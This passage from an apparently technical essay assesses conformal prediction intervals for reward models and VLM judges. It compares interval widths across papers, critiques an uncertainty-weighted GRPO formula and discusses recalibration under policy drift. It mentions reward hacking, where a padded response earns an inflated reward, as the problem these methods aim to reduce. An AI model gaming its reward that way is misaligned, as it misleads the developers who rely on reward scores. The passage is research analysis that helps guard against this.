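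Average width is more informative than coverage, because at 90% coverage the matched intervals are a quarter narrower than the constant ones. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* for models that rate answers about images from 1 to 5. They built intervals from the probabilities the judge assigned to the five ratings. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the best method covered 90.0% of human ratings with an average width of 3.05, on a scale only 4 points wide. Split conformal covered 89.5% with an average width of 3.23, so information about individual answers narrowed the intervals by only about 6%.

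A standard quantile-based method, closely related to the one Pan and colleagues use, did worse. After rounding to whole ratings, it gave every answer an interval from 1 to 5, so its coverage was 100% but its intervals were useless. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to weak inputs, since the five probabilities carry little information about the human rating. They also found intervals 4.5 times narrower on an image-captioning dataset that combines several annotators' scores. The task there is simpler, but part of the width on the first dataset probably comes from relying on one person's rating, because the interval has to account for that rater's quirks as well as the model's uncertainty.

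### Errors among the most certain half

Pan and colleagues rank test responses by uncertainty, keep the most certain half and measure how accurate the predicted ratings are. The ratings are helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall score in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the mean squared error. They do not report coverage or widths.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
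|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Split conformal | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Best competing method | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Split conformal normally gives every response the same width, so it has no basis for choosing a half, and its errors are close to those of the random half. This makes it an unintended control for the last row, where the much lower errors are good evidence that the widths are not arbitrary. The last row's lead over the best competitor is small except on PKU-SafeRLHF.

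Some of the gain could still come from better predictions overall, since the paper doesn't give each method's error on the full test set. The interval widths may also follow the predicted reward. The paper reports both squared error and R², which compares that error with the variance of the ratings in the selected half, so the variance can be calculated. On UltraFeedback it is about 3.4 in a random half and 1.9 in the half that the new method selects. The "certain" responses therefore cluster in part of the scale, as they would if high scores came with narrow intervals. On PKU-SafeRLHF the variance falls much less, from about 1.2 to 0.9. Selecting half the responses with a curve fitted to the predicted reward, then comparing the errors, would show how much the widths add.

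### Interval width as a weight in GRPO

The intervals are meant to protect GRPO from rewards like the 20 for the padded tip. Pan and colleagues treat each reward as a true value plus noise, and compute

noise = interval width / 1.64

signal² = variance of the group's rewards − average noise²

weighted advantage = signal² / (signal² + noise²) × (reward − group mean) / signal.

If the average noise² exceeds the group's variance, signal² becomes a tiny positive constant. The fraction in the last line is close to 1 for a precise reward and close to 0 for a noisy one. The conversion from width to noise looks wrong by a factor of two. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so 1.64 is the right divisor for half the width. Dividing the full width by 1.64 quadruples the noise variance.

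In the earlier example, the group's mean reward was 9 and its variance about 44. Suppose the noise is 10 for the padded response and 1 for the other three. Then signal² is about 18, and the padded response's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40, as intended. But the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the group mean still gives the padded response full weight. The useful response's reward was 8 and the three unpadded responses average 5.3, so a mean that discounted the padded response enough would have put the useful one above average. If the padded response's noise were 14, the average squared noise would exceed the group's variance, and all four responses would contribute almost nothing to training.

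The method changes training even when every width is the same. Pan and colleagues describe this case as equivalent to ordinary GRPO, but the formula multiplies each group's advantages by signal / (standard deviation of the group's rewards). With a noise of 2, this factor is 0.87 for a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 4, and 0.42 for a group with 2.2. Groups with nearly equal rewards therefore count for less. This reweighting may well help, since ordinary GRPO magnifies tiny differences, but it requires no information about individual responses. A training run with constant widths would be the natural comparison. According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the experiments are offline, and Pan and colleagues leave wider tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

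### After the policy leaves the calibration data

The coverage guarantee requires new responses to come from the same source as the held-out ones, but optimisation is designed to change the responses. Suppose training moves the policy in the invented example until all of its responses get high rewards and 90% of them are hard. Intervals matched to difficulty still cover 90% of ratings. Constant intervals cover 82%. Intervals that depend only on the reward cover 64%, because they are narrowest for high-reward responses.

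Even the matched intervals remain valid only because the hard responses are no worse than before. They would not cover an error like the padded tip's, whose score was 17 points too high. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) interprets overoptimisation as a mismatch of this kind. The reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's, even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

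Statisticians can correct for a known change by giving more weight to the held-out responses that have become more likely. Each weight is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional problems. Developers can compute them when a known language model wrote the held-out responses, but the values may be extreme. If the new policy makes each token 2% more likely, a 500-token response becomes about 20,000 times as likely, and a few such responses would determine the interval.

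Recalibrating during training is more practical. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers to sample for each problem, and periodically recomputes the thresholds with answers from the current policy. This cut the number of samples by 49% to 70% at about the same accuracy. The problems come from mathematics, science and programming, where a program can check the answers, so fresh calibration labels take almost no effort to produce.

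For open-ended answers, each recalibration needs new human ratings, though perhaps not many. With 200 ratings, the true coverage of a 90% interval is typically within about two percentage points of the target. Recalibration would restore average coverage without making the interval widths informative. However, developers could use the same ratings to check whether wider intervals go with larger errors among responses with similar rewards.
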